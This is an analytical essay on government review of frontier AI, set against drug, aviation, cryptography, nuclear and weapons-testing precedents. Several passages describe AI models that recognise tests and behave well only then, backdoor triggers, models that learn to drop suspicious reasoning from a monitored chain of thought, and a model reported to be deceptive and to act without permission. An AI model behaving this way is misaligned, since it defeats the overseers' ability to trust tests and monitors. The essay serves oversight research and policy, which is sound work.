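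It is much easier to justify a refusal with tests than with an understanding of the design. In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and inclined to go ahead without permission, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI did not need to know why the model behaved this way to decide against releasing it. A government laboratory could likewise block many bad systems on test results alone, and would need to understand a system's design mainly when the system passes.

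The arithmetic also holds only if the trials resemble real use, which is difficult to arrange for systems that work alone for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a long-running model, the company saw new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed. It paused access, built new tests from the incidents, and concluded that a test should match the variety and length of the tasks the model will do in practice. A laboratory that sees a system only before release has to guess what those tasks will be.

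Trials also have to be independent. If the 300 trials are 10 scenarios, each worded 30 ways, and every version of a scenario always gives the same result, the laboratory has only 10 independent results, and the exact upper bound rises from 1% to 26%. When results are only partly correlated, a common rough correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With *m* = 30 and *ρ* = 0.2, the 300 trials count as about 44 independent trials, and the bound is about 7%.

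A model that detects tests undermines the calculation more seriously. Suppose it recognises a fraction *d* of the tests and behaves well in all of those. Only the other *n*(1 − *d*) trials show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the bound becomes 3/[*n*(1 − *d*)]. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, 300 clean trials give a bound of about 10% instead of 1%. If it recognises all of them, no number of trials gives a bound. The laboratory also doesn't know *d*. To estimate it, someone has to find out which tests the model recognised, which means looking beyond its answers.

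Finally, the bound applies to inputs drawn at random from ordinary use, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. Suppose a backdoor responds to one sequence of ten tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible sequences. The person who planted the backdoor knows which one triggers it, but random testing will almost certainly miss it.

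### What reviewers can read inside a model

Russell told the Senate that large language models are black boxes even though anyone with access can examine their internals, because those internals are "largely impossible to understand". Researchers had already published hundreds of papers trying to understand them. He compared mechanistic interpretability, which studies how networks compute their answers, to neuroscience with better instruments. He also thought language models might be forming objectives of their own and that nobody had a way to find out what those objectives were.

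By 2026 developers were using some of these internal signals in daily operations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's system of activation classifiers, programs that look for warning patterns in a network's internal activity. They run on every token the model produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which check the model's actions and any available reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

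This is real progress since Russell's testimony, but a classifier mostly flags behaviour rather than explaining it. It learns from examples of the behaviour its makers want to catch, so it may miss kinds they have never seen. A reviewer also can't use it to learn what the model is trying to do or how it will behave next year with different tools. To use such a classifier on a company's model, a state laboratory would need white-box access and enough skill to judge whether the examples were good.

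Written reasoning is easier to use because a reviewer can read it without knowing anything about the model's weights. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI uses the word *monitorability* for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes that it is about to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

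Training can easily make this evidence unreliable. If the program that scores a model's work can also see its reasoning and mark down suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out and cheat anyway. OpenAI's guidelines therefore say that automated graders shouldn't see the chain of thought, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A reviewer who wants to rely on written reasoning has to find out whether the developer followed this rule throughout training.

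The evidence may also get worse as models improve. OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as capabilities grow, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expects "further degradation" in the main methods of auditing alignment, and expects models to become more aware that they are being trained or tested. He wrote this in a November 2026 post, which David Manheim quotes at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). If Pachocki is right, government reviewers will lose the evidence that takes the least expertise to read, starting with the most advanced systems.

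### Whether the requirement is a ban in disguise

The most obvious objection is that nobody can meet the requirement, because developers don't fully understand their own models. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which levels of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token in a text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. On OpenAI's main measure, a logarithm of perplexity, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the latest models below 0.8. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7 and says he doesn't know what they will be.

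Florida's attorney general cited the same admission in September 2026, when he asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI had guardrails approved by a third party. In the filing, which Mowshowitz quotes, he says the defendants admit that "they provide a service without fully knowing how it works".

If "understand" means being able to explain everything the weights do, the objection is correct and the requirement would stop all frontier development. Some supporters may accept that result. Russell argued that opacity causes severe problems for safety and regulation. He proposed setting basic safety requirements and taking systems off the market if they violate them. On that view, developers rather than regulators have to solve the problem of opacity.

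On a weaker reading, understanding a design means that people can tell what the system is doing and catch it when it goes wrong. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a limit of this kind in November 2026. Developers would have to show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Pachocki had asked for limits that developers would not cross until their ability to "understand and monitor" AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to monitoring the chain of thought. A rule like this allows a system, whether current or future, only if monitoring works on it.

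These proposals rely on developers to understand the AI design. InfoCom points out that Altman and Brockman leave open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. To use the limits in law, a state would have to check that the developer's monitoring works and that the model is below the limit.

The second check uses a single number, perplexity, but companies divide text into tokens differently, which distorts comparisons in a way that an official without expertise would miss. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total error of 12 units. If one splits the passage into 10 tokens and the other into 15, the first scores 1.2 per token and the second 0.8, though neither is better. Manheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit. Outsiders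 also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come from the company's internal code. Officials would still need an expert to interpret perplexity, as they would with Hibbard's threshold of operations per second.

Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, gives a different reason not to wait for full understanding. He thinks a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades. He wants companies to adopt rough safety commitments early and revise them often as problems appear, much as they develop their products. In his view, critics should worry less about the lack of rigour and more about whether companies keep revising their commitments and settle the open questions.

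This is a good argument against demanding a complete theory first. It works less well for irreversible failures, because revising the rules afterwards doesn't repair the damage. It is also compatible with a more modest requirement, under which a government asks for the understanding that experts can achieve now and raises the standard as the science improves.

### Simple designs and slow reviewers

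Another objection is that reviewers would favour designs that are easy to understand over designs that are safe. Hibbard's rule that a machine should seek human happiness is easy to understand, but Yudkowsky's mannequin example shows how badly a machine could behave if it followed that rule.

*Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* makes a broader version of this point through short stories about a fictional agency, the AMSA. In one, an engineer suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities, but her manager orders her to work instead on the model's slightly worse recognition of people with facial tattoos, because the agency's outdated rules cover that problem. In another, a small group can't get permission to use computing power for a harmless interpretability experiment, while large AI and defence companies get permission by filling in a web form.

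The stories are meant to illustrate patterns, not to predict events, and their picture of bureaucracy is plausible. Alice's agency follows a checklist that Congress approved before a relevant technique existed, and nobody there seems able to see that her concern matters more. A reviewer who understood the model might have taken her side, so her story isn't really about too much understanding. The interpretability story is harder to answer, because officials tend to trust applicants they already know, and expertise alone doesn't fix that. The agency could reduce this bias by asking applicants what they can show about how a system behaves instead of prescribing how to build it.

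The requirement could also limit progress to the pace of the slowest reviewer. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, describes something like this in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. He argues that an executive order on AI had created a licensing system that was voluntary only in name. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was apparently going only to a small set of US companies at the government's request. Nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to show to get permission. Ball expected officials to refuse every request until they had a standard that made them confident, and he doubted that they had the expert staff to write a good one soon.

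Ball's account is one participant's view of a few chaotic weeks, but it also supports the other side of the argument. The officials he describes were slow because they didn't understand the systems, and they had taken the power to refuse anyway. Removing the requirement to understand would leave them just as nervous. More experts, a public standard and a deadline would each probably make them faster.

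Delay has disadvantages, especially if a competitor or another country doesn't wait, but companies already accept some of them. OpenAI says that its demands for evidence slow its releases, and it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work. Altman and Brockman cite the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards, since a shared delay wouldn't put the more careful company behind.

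### Liability and private auditors

The remaining objection is that a state can oversee many things without understanding how they work. For example, regulators have approved drugs when nobody knew how they worked. For AI, the main candidates for this kind of oversight are liability, private auditors and safety cases.

Under liability, the state leaves the design alone and makes the developer pay for harm. This gives the developer, who knows the most about the system, a reason to be careful. Mowshowitz would tolerate some expected interference with other people's systems during training if OpenAI could easily afford the damage and did pay for it, but he thinks the situation may be very different if the damage has no limit. A company can't pay for a catastrophe that causes more damage than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little in the cases that worry supporters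 of state review. Courts also need to decide what caused an accident and whether the developer took reasonable care, so someone eventually has to explain the system to them.

Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom proposes that the government set standards for outcomes and license independent organisations to check that developers meet them. These private auditors would do the technical work before release, and developers who opted in would get partial protection from some kinds of liability. Freedman hopes this would separate the facts from the political choices. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar system in 2023.

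Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, responds with the example of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash. The government certified the agencies, but the banks paid them. If an agency wouldn't give a bundle of loans the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. Any penalty for bad ratings was years away and too small to threaten the agency, while an agency that refused business lost market share immediately. Scholl also mentions the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who paid a fine of just $745,000.

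Scholl's examples show what can go wrong when the applicant pays the examiner and can choose another one. A state could assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund, which would remove much of their incentive to please the applicant. It would still need enough expertise to identify a bad auditor before an accident happens, and to write standards that auditors could measure. "The system must not deceive its operators" is a reasonable standard for an outcome, but someone has to know whether any available test can detect a violation.

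### Safety cases as a substitute

A safety case requires the developer to explain why a system should be considered safe. The reviewer still has to judge whether the developer's reasons are good, but doesn't have to come up with them.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. This is the part of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Safety cases usually concern a finished product, so the proposal would move the examination much earlier. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" for these documents. It admits that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

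Under OpenAI's guidelines, the developer should cover the training itself, the containment of the model and live monitoring. According to 卜's Chinese summary, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the team checks its data and training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating, and tracks whether the model recognises tests and adapts to them. It keeps tamper-proof records of what its agents do. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run stops automatically. Another employee then writes a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the team's case, and the team has to answer it. Leaders including the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run.

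Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. Auditors would get enough access to check the case, and the company says it is already applying the guidelines internally. A government could adopt the same structure and add its own veto. The dissent would be especially useful to a state laboratory with few specialists, since its reviewers could start from the objections of someone who knows the system well. They would have to remember that the dissenter has the same employer as the team.

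The work of Apollo Research helps clarify what a reviewer needs to know. Apollo is one of four outside organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 to assess its safeguards. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six will spend four months on four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers.

The first claim is that training did not reward subversion. To check it, a reviewer has to examine the training data and the grading programs and understand how a model could earn a high score dishonestly. The second is that strong tests do not bring out subversive behaviour. Checking this requires skill in provoking such behaviour and the statistics described above. The third is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. To confirm this, a reviewer has to know whether the company's logs are complete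 and whether its monitors would have flagged an attempt. The last is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. To judge this, a reviewer has to know how reliable written reasoning and internal signals are for the model under review.

Checking these claims doesn't require knowing what every weight does. A competent reviewer could reject the first claim after finding one badly designed grader. But checking any of the four claims takes people who could do some of the developer's own work, and an official who only understands the general form of a safety case couldn't do it. A weaker version of the requirement of government understandability therefore still holds: a government that relies on safety cases needs experts who can follow the argument and test its premises.

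Even such experts may struggle to notice what a safety case leaves out. Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's guidelines a good list but worries that they rely on enumerating risks. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, and he doesn't see that in the guidelines. He doubts that following all of them would produce an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A reviewer with moderate training can check that each safeguard on a list exists, but noticing that the list omits a danger requires knowing enough about the system to think of that danger independently.

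## How governments have reviewed other complex technologies

Governments can use safety cases to judge products that somebody else designed, but they also have decades of experience with other methods in medicine, aviation, cryptography and weapons. That experience is evidence about how much a reviewer has to understand and what else a reviewer needs.

### Medicines that nobody could explain

In 1970 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved lithium as a treatment for mania. Nobody could explain how it calmed patients, and researchers still debate the mechanism. The FDA relied on clinical evidence that patients got better.

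Since 1962, US law has required drug makers to prove through "adequate and well-controlled" studies that a drug works. In the usual design, researchers assign patients at random to the new drug or to a placebo. With enough patients, the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If one group does much better, the drug is the likely cause, even if researchers don't know how it works in the body.

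Even when a drug's mechanism is unknown, FDA reviewers know its chemical structure and purity, what it did to animals at several doses, and how quickly the body clears it. They also receive data on individual patients, so their own statisticians can redo the company's analysis.

The best-known success of government drug reviewers was delaying the approval of thalidomide, a sedative already sold in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, received the application in 1960. She judged the evidence of safety too weak and kept asking the company for more. Meanwhile, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Kelsey did not know how thalidomide damaged embryos and did not need to, because she could withhold approval until the company supplied better evidence.

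Trials can also miss serious harm. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a longer trial found more heart attacks and strokes, mainly in people who had taken it for over 18 months. Most patients in the trials before approval had taken it for much less time. Trials can miss rare side effects too, for the same reason that passing tests proves little about an AI system's rare failures. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has about a 74% chance of including no such case. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects after approval and can take a drug off the market.

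The FDA can approve a drug without knowing how it works if trials show that it is safe and effective. Otherwise, lithium would have stayed off the market for decades. Similar trials could work for some AI products. A health service could give a diagnostic system to randomly chosen clinics and compare patient survival there with survival at other clinics, without examining the system's weights. Trials suit harms that affect patients one at a time and slowly enough for doctors to notice and stop them. They are poorly suited to an AI that could help someone release a pathogen, because most of the victims would never have used the product and the first failure could be a disaster.

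### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had bigger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some extreme manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the nose was too high. MCAS used only one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings made it repeatedly push the nose down on two nearly new aircraft, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

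The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in March 2017 as the twelfth variant of a design it first certified in 1967. Some of the manufacturer's employees did part of the checking, under a long-standing arrangement in which the FAA authorises them to act on its behalf while the manufacturer still pays them.

Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for 18 months and received about 600,000 pages of records. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), they blamed faulty technical assumptions at Boeing, a lack of openness by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". They traced the insufficient oversight to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and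 FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists further factors from the investigation, including pressure to keep up production, a culture of concealment, and "conflicted representation" by Boeing employees who were supposed to act for the FAA.

The staff also found that Boeing's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it, and that pilots did not know about it because Boeing had removed references to it. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within about four seconds, but one of its own test pilots had taken ten seconds in a simulated failure and described the result as catastrophic. Oversight of MCAS within the FAA was fragmented.

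Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure considered two fatal crashes of a compliant aircraft within five months clear evidence that the regulatory system itself needed repair.

MCAS was far simpler than a trained AI model, and FAA engineers could have understood it. After the second crash, regulators grounded the aircraft and examined a redesign in which the software compares readings from two sensors. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. The first review had failed largely because information about the system did not reach people who were both able and free to act on it. A government that can't understand AI designs would have this problem too.

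The FAA had delegated checks for decades while flying became much safer, so the case does not prove that delegation always fails. But a regulator must know enough to decide which checks to do itself, and here the FAA misjudged a system that could bring down the aircraft.

Certifying the MAX as a variant also has a parallel in AI. Developers often release a new version of a model with more tools or further training. A reviewer might look only at the changes the developer lists, and miss that a small change has a much larger effect in combination with the rest of the system.

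### An open cipher competition and a suspect standard

NIST, which houses the American AI testing centre, also sets encryption standards. Two of these, from the same decade, had very different histories.

In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers anywhere in the world to submit a cipher for a new Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It accepted 15 designs in 1998 and published them for anyone to attack. The entrants had good reason to find flaws in one another's designs, and cryptographers at the first conference broke one candidate, Magenta, almost as soon as its designers presented it. NIST reduced the field to five in 1999, chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, in 2000, and issued the standard in 2001. NIST's staff had to judge the attacks and arguments that others published, but they didn't have to find every weakness themselves.

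The cipher has held up for 25 years, but its reviewers made one notable mistake about its use on real machines. NIST had considered table lookups, a common operation, safe from attackers who measure how long a computation takes. By 2005 researchers had shown that these timings could reveal the secret key. The cipher's mathematics was sound, but reviewers also needed to consider the processor that would run it. Similarly, the tools and software around an AI model can create dangers that a review of its weights would miss.

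NIST's other standard was a generator of the random numbers that encryption needs to make keys. iTnews' *NIST formally chops NSA-tainted random number generator* reports that the algorithm, Dual_EC_DRBG, became part of a NIST standard in 2006. Documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggested that the NSA had written the algorithm. The NSA both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones.

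The weakness takes only a little algebra. The generator holds a secret number *s* and uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. On such a curve it is easy to multiply a point by a whole number, but practically impossible to work backwards from the result to the number. At each step the generator outputs most of the first coordinate of *sQ*, and takes the first coordinate of *sP* as its next secret number. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person sees an output, tries about 65,000 possibilities for the 16 bits that are missing, recovers *sQ*, and multiplies it by *d*:

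*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*.

This gives away the next secret number, and with it everything the generator will produce afterwards.

Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. They could prove that a suitable *d* existed, but not that anyone knew it. The standard stayed in place for six more years, until the leaks. Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) describes documents suggesting deliberate sabotage. According to Silicon UK's *NIST Stops Recommending Controversial Random Number Generator*, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA to use the algorithm in its products. RSA denied this. In April 2014 NIST removed the algorithm from its draft guidance and kept the other three methods. It completed the revision in 2015.

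The evidence of sabotage is strong but indirect, since nobody has published the number *d* or shown that the NSA has it. A standards body should have rejected the algorithm anyway. Its designers had not shown how they chose *P* and *Q*, and other generators did the same job without that risk. NIST had relied on the NSA's expertise. The outside committee that reviewed the affair in 2014 urged NIST to build up more expertise of its own so that it could judge the NSA's advice independently.

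An intelligence agency may have a similar conflict over AI, because a flaw that endangers the public can also give the agency a way into an adversary's system. The NSA helps test AI models, so it is important that someone else can check its conclusions.

The AES method is harder to transfer. Publishing a cipher does little harm because its security depends on a secret key that each user chooses, but publishing the weights of a model with dangerous abilities gives those abilities to everyone who downloads it. Cryptographers also agreed on what counted as breaking a cipher, while people who attack an AI model often disagree about whether its response was dangerous, let alone immoral. A state could borrow part of the method by giving rival teams secure access to a model, rewarding them for the flaws they find, and publishing whatever it safely can.

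### Nuclear weapons without explosive tests

The United States has not conducted a nuclear test explosion since 1992, but its three weapons laboratories must still judge every year whether each type of weapon is safe and would work. Los Alamos and Livermore are responsible for the nuclear explosives, and Sandia for the non-nuclear components. President Clinton ordered the yearly assessment in 1995, when he announced that the country would negotiate a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, and Congress later wrote it into law.

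*The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes how Los Alamos assesses its nuclear weapons each year. Scientists examine weapons from the stockpile, fly some of them without a nuclear explosion, run experiments on materials and parts, and simulate the rest on computers. If they find an anomaly, such as a manufacturing defect or damage from ageing, they investigate its cause and its effect on the weapon. Managers at Los Alamos and Sandia then summarise the year's evidence in a report on each type of weapon. Los Alamos managers review the first draft, a wider group that includes Livermore reviews the second, and the Los Alamos deputy directors review the third.

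The laboratories call one of their main methods "quantification of margins and uncertainties". Suppose, with invented numbers, that one stage of a weapon must deliver at least 10 units of energy to set off the next, and that scientists expect it to deliver 14. The margin *M* is 4. If the combined uncertainty *U* in the two figures is 2, then *M*/*U* = 2, and the weapon should work even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. If ageing raises the uncertainty to 4, the ratio falls to 1, and the margin only just covers the uncertainty. The method requires scientists to know roughly where failure begins, which they know from physics and the records of more than 1,000 past explosions.

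Two groups challenge the result. The director of Los Alamos appoints a "red team" with experts from all three laboratories to read the drafts and interview staff. Separately, according to Shalles, four teams from Livermore assess the Los Alamos weapons (the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads). Both groups brief the director, who must summarise their findings in a letter to the secretaries of energy and defense.

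PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* reproduces the current law, which entitles teams from the rival laboratory to all data from stockpile inspections and past underground tests, and directs them to do their own calculations and experiments. The law requires red teams but makes the rival teams optional. Each director must say whether any problem requires an explosive test and identify anything that makes an accurate judgement harder to reach. The two secretaries may add comments but must pass the reports to the president unchanged.

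Outsiders can't tell how well this process works, because the law requires the reports to the president and Congress to be classified. The United States also hasn't exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 to check the assessments. The procedure looks sound and the scientists are highly qualified, but the public evidence that their judgements are accurate is mostly indirect.

Of the five cases, this one best supports the idea that government scientists can judge a complex design without a full test. But these scientists work at the institutions that designed the weapons, hold the test records and employ people who have spent their whole careers on these weapons. A government laboratory that receives a company's model a few weeks before release has none of these advantages.

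The procedure would be easier to copy than the knowledge. A state could give two laboratories the same access to an AI model and require each to challenge the other's conclusions in writing. To match what Livermore does, the second laboratory would need the model's training records and enough computing power to train altered versions of the model, as well as permission to query it.

### The Pentagon's test office

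Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the scandals behind the decision included M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The services have their own test teams, but the office oversees their tests of major weapons, checks whether the conditions are realistic, and reports to the secretary of defense and Congress.

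The Pentagon's weapons testing office has found many problems. Military Times' *Pentagon says it will reopen weapons testing reports to public* (2023) describes a report on 2021 in which the office listed faults in the F-35 fighter's communications, navigation, cybersecurity and targeting. The office can also say that the evidence is inadequate. In its report on fiscal year 2024, it could not draw definitive conclusions about a new radar-jamming system from the tests done by then, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Weapons Tester Says Next-Gen Jammer Issues Now Software Related*.

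In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30. He called the lost functions redundant and not required by law, and expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. Not all 126 posts were filled. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) counts 106 civilians at the time, while an earlier Military Times report counts only 82.

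The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, studied the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The remaining staff told auditors that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months, because the order stopped work on a contract with the outside institute that managed the data. According to GAO, the testing office had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026, but the number of weapons programmes on its oversight list had fallen from 265 to 173 in a year.

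The staff cuts do not explain all of that fall, because some programmes had finished testing and the Pentagon had merged or cancelled others. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that the auditors also found a higher risk of undetected faults but no confirmed case of one. Missed faults may take years to appear, and fewer people are now looking for them.

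On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from the public website. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into a profile of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Adversaries could already have copied the reports, which had been public for years, though the worry is reasonable for some details. Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, argues that the law plainly requires the office to write unclassified reports and post them online. POGO has put its own copies online.

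The office had already left important details out of its public report in 2022. A year later, under pressure from Congress, it promised to restore them. That reversal depended on politicians who cared about the matter, and a reversal now would too.

The main lesson for AI is that even a good reviewer can be cut quickly. The test office had legal independence and four decades of experience, and it reported directly to Congress, yet it lost most of its posts within weeks. An AI laboratory set up by a minister's decision rather than by law would be even easier to shrink. A budget fixed by statute, or a second reviewer in another department, might offer some protection.

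The Pentagon also builds AI itself, with more than 300 projects under way. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey in which officials answered questions about ten of them. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The unit that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but the officials said more access to expert staff would help.

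### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Aircraft and warheads obey physical laws that engineers know well. An engineer who has measured the load on a wing at two speeds can usually calculate the load at a speed in between. There is no settled theory of this kind for trained models. Libert and colleagues' experiments with reworded scenarios suggest that a model may handle two requests safely and fail on a third that looks to a human like a mixture of them. Because nobody knows where failure begins, AI reviewers can't calculate a margin of safety as the weapons laboratories do. They have to rely on trials, which puts them in a position closer to the FDA's.

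Drug trials, however, depend on the product staying the same, and a developer may replace an AI model within months. NIST took more than four years to go from its call for ciphers to a finished standard. A developer that released a new model every four months would release a dozen during a review of that length. The FDA has partly addressed this problem for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan of future changes, with the tests each one must pass, and later make those changes without a new application. This works when the manufacturer can predict the changes, but it would not cover a new general-purpose model whose abilities surprise its developers.

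An AI model may recognise that it is being tested, a problem with no equivalent in medicine. Researchers often hide from patients and doctors who is receiving the real drug, because expectations can affect the results, but the drug itself cannot detect a trial. The nearest precedent comes from car engines. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. University researchers had found the first signs by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Reviewers of AI could likewise compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its real use, although a dangerous model could do harm before they had enough records. Volkswagen's deception was also easier to prove, because engineers had written it into software that investigators could read, whereas a model might learn to behave differently in tests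 without anyone intending it.

Another difference is that much of the practical knowledge of how to train a frontier AI model belongs to the few companies whose products the government would review. By contrast, the weapons laboratories employ the designers of the weapons they assess, NIST could call on university cryptographers for AES, and the FDA can call on academic doctors and statisticians. A government without enough AI experts will be tempted to let the companies' staff do the checking, as the FAA did with Boeing. It would then have little way to notice if they left something out.

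## What expertise, money and equipment government laboratories have

The less a government's own staff know, the more it has to rely on a company's staff. A laboratory that reviews frontier models needs specialists in the harm a model could do, such as weapons physicists and people who know how to break into computer networks. It also needs people who can design a test and interpret the results, and people who have trained a frontier model and know what tends to go wrong. The US national laboratories are very strong on weapons and infrastructure, and NIST and UK AISI are good at measurement. The US and UK governments are both short of people with recent experience of training frontier models.

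### Knowledge of the harm

A state reviewer's clearest advantage is in nuclear weapons. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment anyone produces it. If a model gives a detailed answer about a warhead, its developer can't easily check it, because hardly anyone at the company is allowed to see the relevant information. A weapons physicist at Livermore or Los Alamos can.

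NIST's centre set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024 to bring this kind of knowledge into the testing of models. The Department of Energy lists ten national laboratories as members: Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and Savannah River. The Pentagon's AI office, the federal cybersecurity agency, the National Institutes of Health and the NSA also joined. Members contribute specialists and equipment, develop tests together, and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. The subjects range from radiological and biological weapons to conventional military uses.

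*US CAISI TRAINS Taskforce Reaches 10-Agency Milestone*, a Tech Jack Solutions brief that cites NIST, reports that the taskforce had more than ten member federal agencies by May 2026. The founding announcement gave no budget or staff numbers, so the taskforce could be a standing team or little more than a list of people to call. A standing team would be much more useful to a reviewer with six weeks.

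The state's advantage is smaller in chemistry, biology and cyberattack. Much of the dangerous knowledge in those fields is in journals, universities and private security firms, although governments have secret intelligence about what real attackers have tried. NIST's centre, CAISSI, has already gone to industry for help. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, tests meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale sells data and tests to AI developers, and Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of it in 2025. CAISSI's own chemists could still check the questions, which takes much less work than writing them.

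### Testing AI for the power grid

Several units at the national laboratories test AI, most of them to see whether it is fit for use in the energy system. Their main sponsor is AI-FORTS, a programme the Energy Department's cybersecurity office launched in 2024. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal contracting, the programme covers attacks that use AI, defences that use AI, and the protection of AI that energy companies have already installed.

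Under this programme, Livermore introduced the Mjölnir testbed in April 2026. It exposes models intended for the energy sector to attacks to see how secure and reliable they are. Sandia's project, Scaled Testing for AI Systems (STAISYS), tests AI in a simulated copy of energy infrastructure, both in normal operation and under cyberattack.

The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods used on Livermore's newer testbed, Stormbreaker. In configuration transfer, testers change one or more of an AI agent's instructions, the user's prompts, the agent's guidance on particular skills, its tools and its surroundings, while keeping the rest fixed. All of these affect how an agent performs, but an ordinary benchmark changes only the model and gives each one the same fixed questions. In limit discovery, testers make a scenario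 steadily harder until the model fails.

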